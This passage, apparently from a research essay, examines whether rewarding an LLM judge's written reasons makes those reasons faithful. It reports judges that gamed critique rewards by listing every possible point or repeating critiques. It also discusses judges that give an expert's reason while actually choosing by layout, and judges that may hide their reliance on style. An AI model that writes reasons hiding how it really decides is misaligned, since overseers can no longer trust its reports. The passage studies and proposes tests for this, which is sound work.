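A reward for reasons depends only on what the judge writes, so it may teach the judge to write plausible reasons instead of its real ones. Suppose the judge comparing the two answers about ibuprofen and warfarin chooses A because of its bullet points. If it says so, its reasons don't match the pharmacist's, and the hybrid reward is zero. If it writes instead that B's advice could cause serious bleeding, the reward is high, even though the bullet points decided its choice.

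Training might teach this judge to check for dangerous advice and base its verdict on what it finds, or it might only teach the judge to write about danger while still choosing by layout. Either way, the reward on this pair is the same. The rewards differ only when the dangerous answer has the better layout, because a judge that still chooses by layout then picks the wrong answer. A verdict-only reward penalizes that mistake too. So the part of the reward meant to improve the reasons does nothing directly to make them honest, and it penalizes a judge that truthfully gives a bad reason.

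*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this problem more generally, listing unfaithful reasoning and excessive length as results of optimizing a stand-in for good reasoning.

Judges have already learned to exploit such rewards. Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall, the share of human points that the judge mentioned. Recall had been the most accurate method in their check of 49 critiques, agreeing with 46 of the hand labels. But in training, the judge learned to write many critiques to cover every possible point, and its benchmark results got worse. They switched to the F1 score, which penalizes extra points, but with longer training the judge began to repeat the same critique many times. Its reward for critiques went up while its reward for verdicts went down. They then told the comparison model to check for repetition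 first.

Average precision, the score in the hybrid reward, may have a similar weakness. Reasons listed after the last match don't lower it, so a judge can add guesses to the end of its list without penalty. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* doesn't report judges doing this.

These tricks are easy to spot in the text. A judge that bases its verdict on layout but gives an expert's reason would be much harder to catch, because its trace would look exactly as intended. This may have happened with remarks about style. They became more common under the verdict-only reward, and the researchers conclude that the judge was relying more on superficial features. If so, the trace showed a real weakness. Under the hybrid reward, these remarks fell back to about their original level, which could mean that the judge relied less on style or that it had stopped mentioning it.

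The benchmark results somewhat support the first explanation. RM-Bench presents good and bad answers in several styles, so a judge that relies on style will make mistakes. On its chat questions, the hybrid reward raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.7% for the 14B judge and from 68.7% to 74.9% for the 30B judge. A judge that had changed only its wording would not have become more accurate. But the extra reward could also have taught the judge to recognise the better answer without making its verdict depend on the reasons it wrote.

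### The missing test of causal dependence

None of these four projects appears to have changed a judge's written reasons to see whether its verdict changed. Sun and colleagues came closest, but they edited the answers instead. They changed an important fact about one answer in each of 1,000 pairs and checked whether the judge's new reasons took the change into account. For example, if an editor corrected the conversion error in the light-travel answer, the judge should stop mentioning that error.

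| Judge | Reasons reflect the edit | Reasons repeat the outdated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 93.4% | 7.3% |

After training, the reasons depended more closely on what the answers said, which suggests that the judges hadn't merely learned stock phrases. But a judge could describe both versions accurately and still choose between them based on layout. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the reasons reflect how the model decides.

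The reasons-only reward failed to produce a judge whose verdicts followed from its reasons, and the hybrid reward could leave the same gap. It makes good reasons and right verdicts occur together, but a judge could learn to produce each separately. It might pick the better answer immediately and also reproduce what experts usually say about such answers.

A researcher could take the verdict-only and hybrid versions of the same model from these experiments, swap the faults that each trace attributes to the two answers, and ask for a verdict immediately. If the hybrid judge changed its verdict more often, rewarding the reasons would have strengthened their influence. Adding a misleading label, such as an expert's name, to one answer would test whether the traces are honest. If both judges were equally swayed but the hybrid judge mentioned the label less often, the reward would have made its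 traces less open.

Developers could also directly reward a judge when its verdict depends on its trace. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded this dependence in models that solve puzzles, the answers came to depend more on the traces and accuracy stayed about the same. A judge might exploit that reward too, because their measure is high when the model remains undecided for most of the trace. The judge could raise its score by withholding any preference until the last sentence, whatever reasons it had given before.
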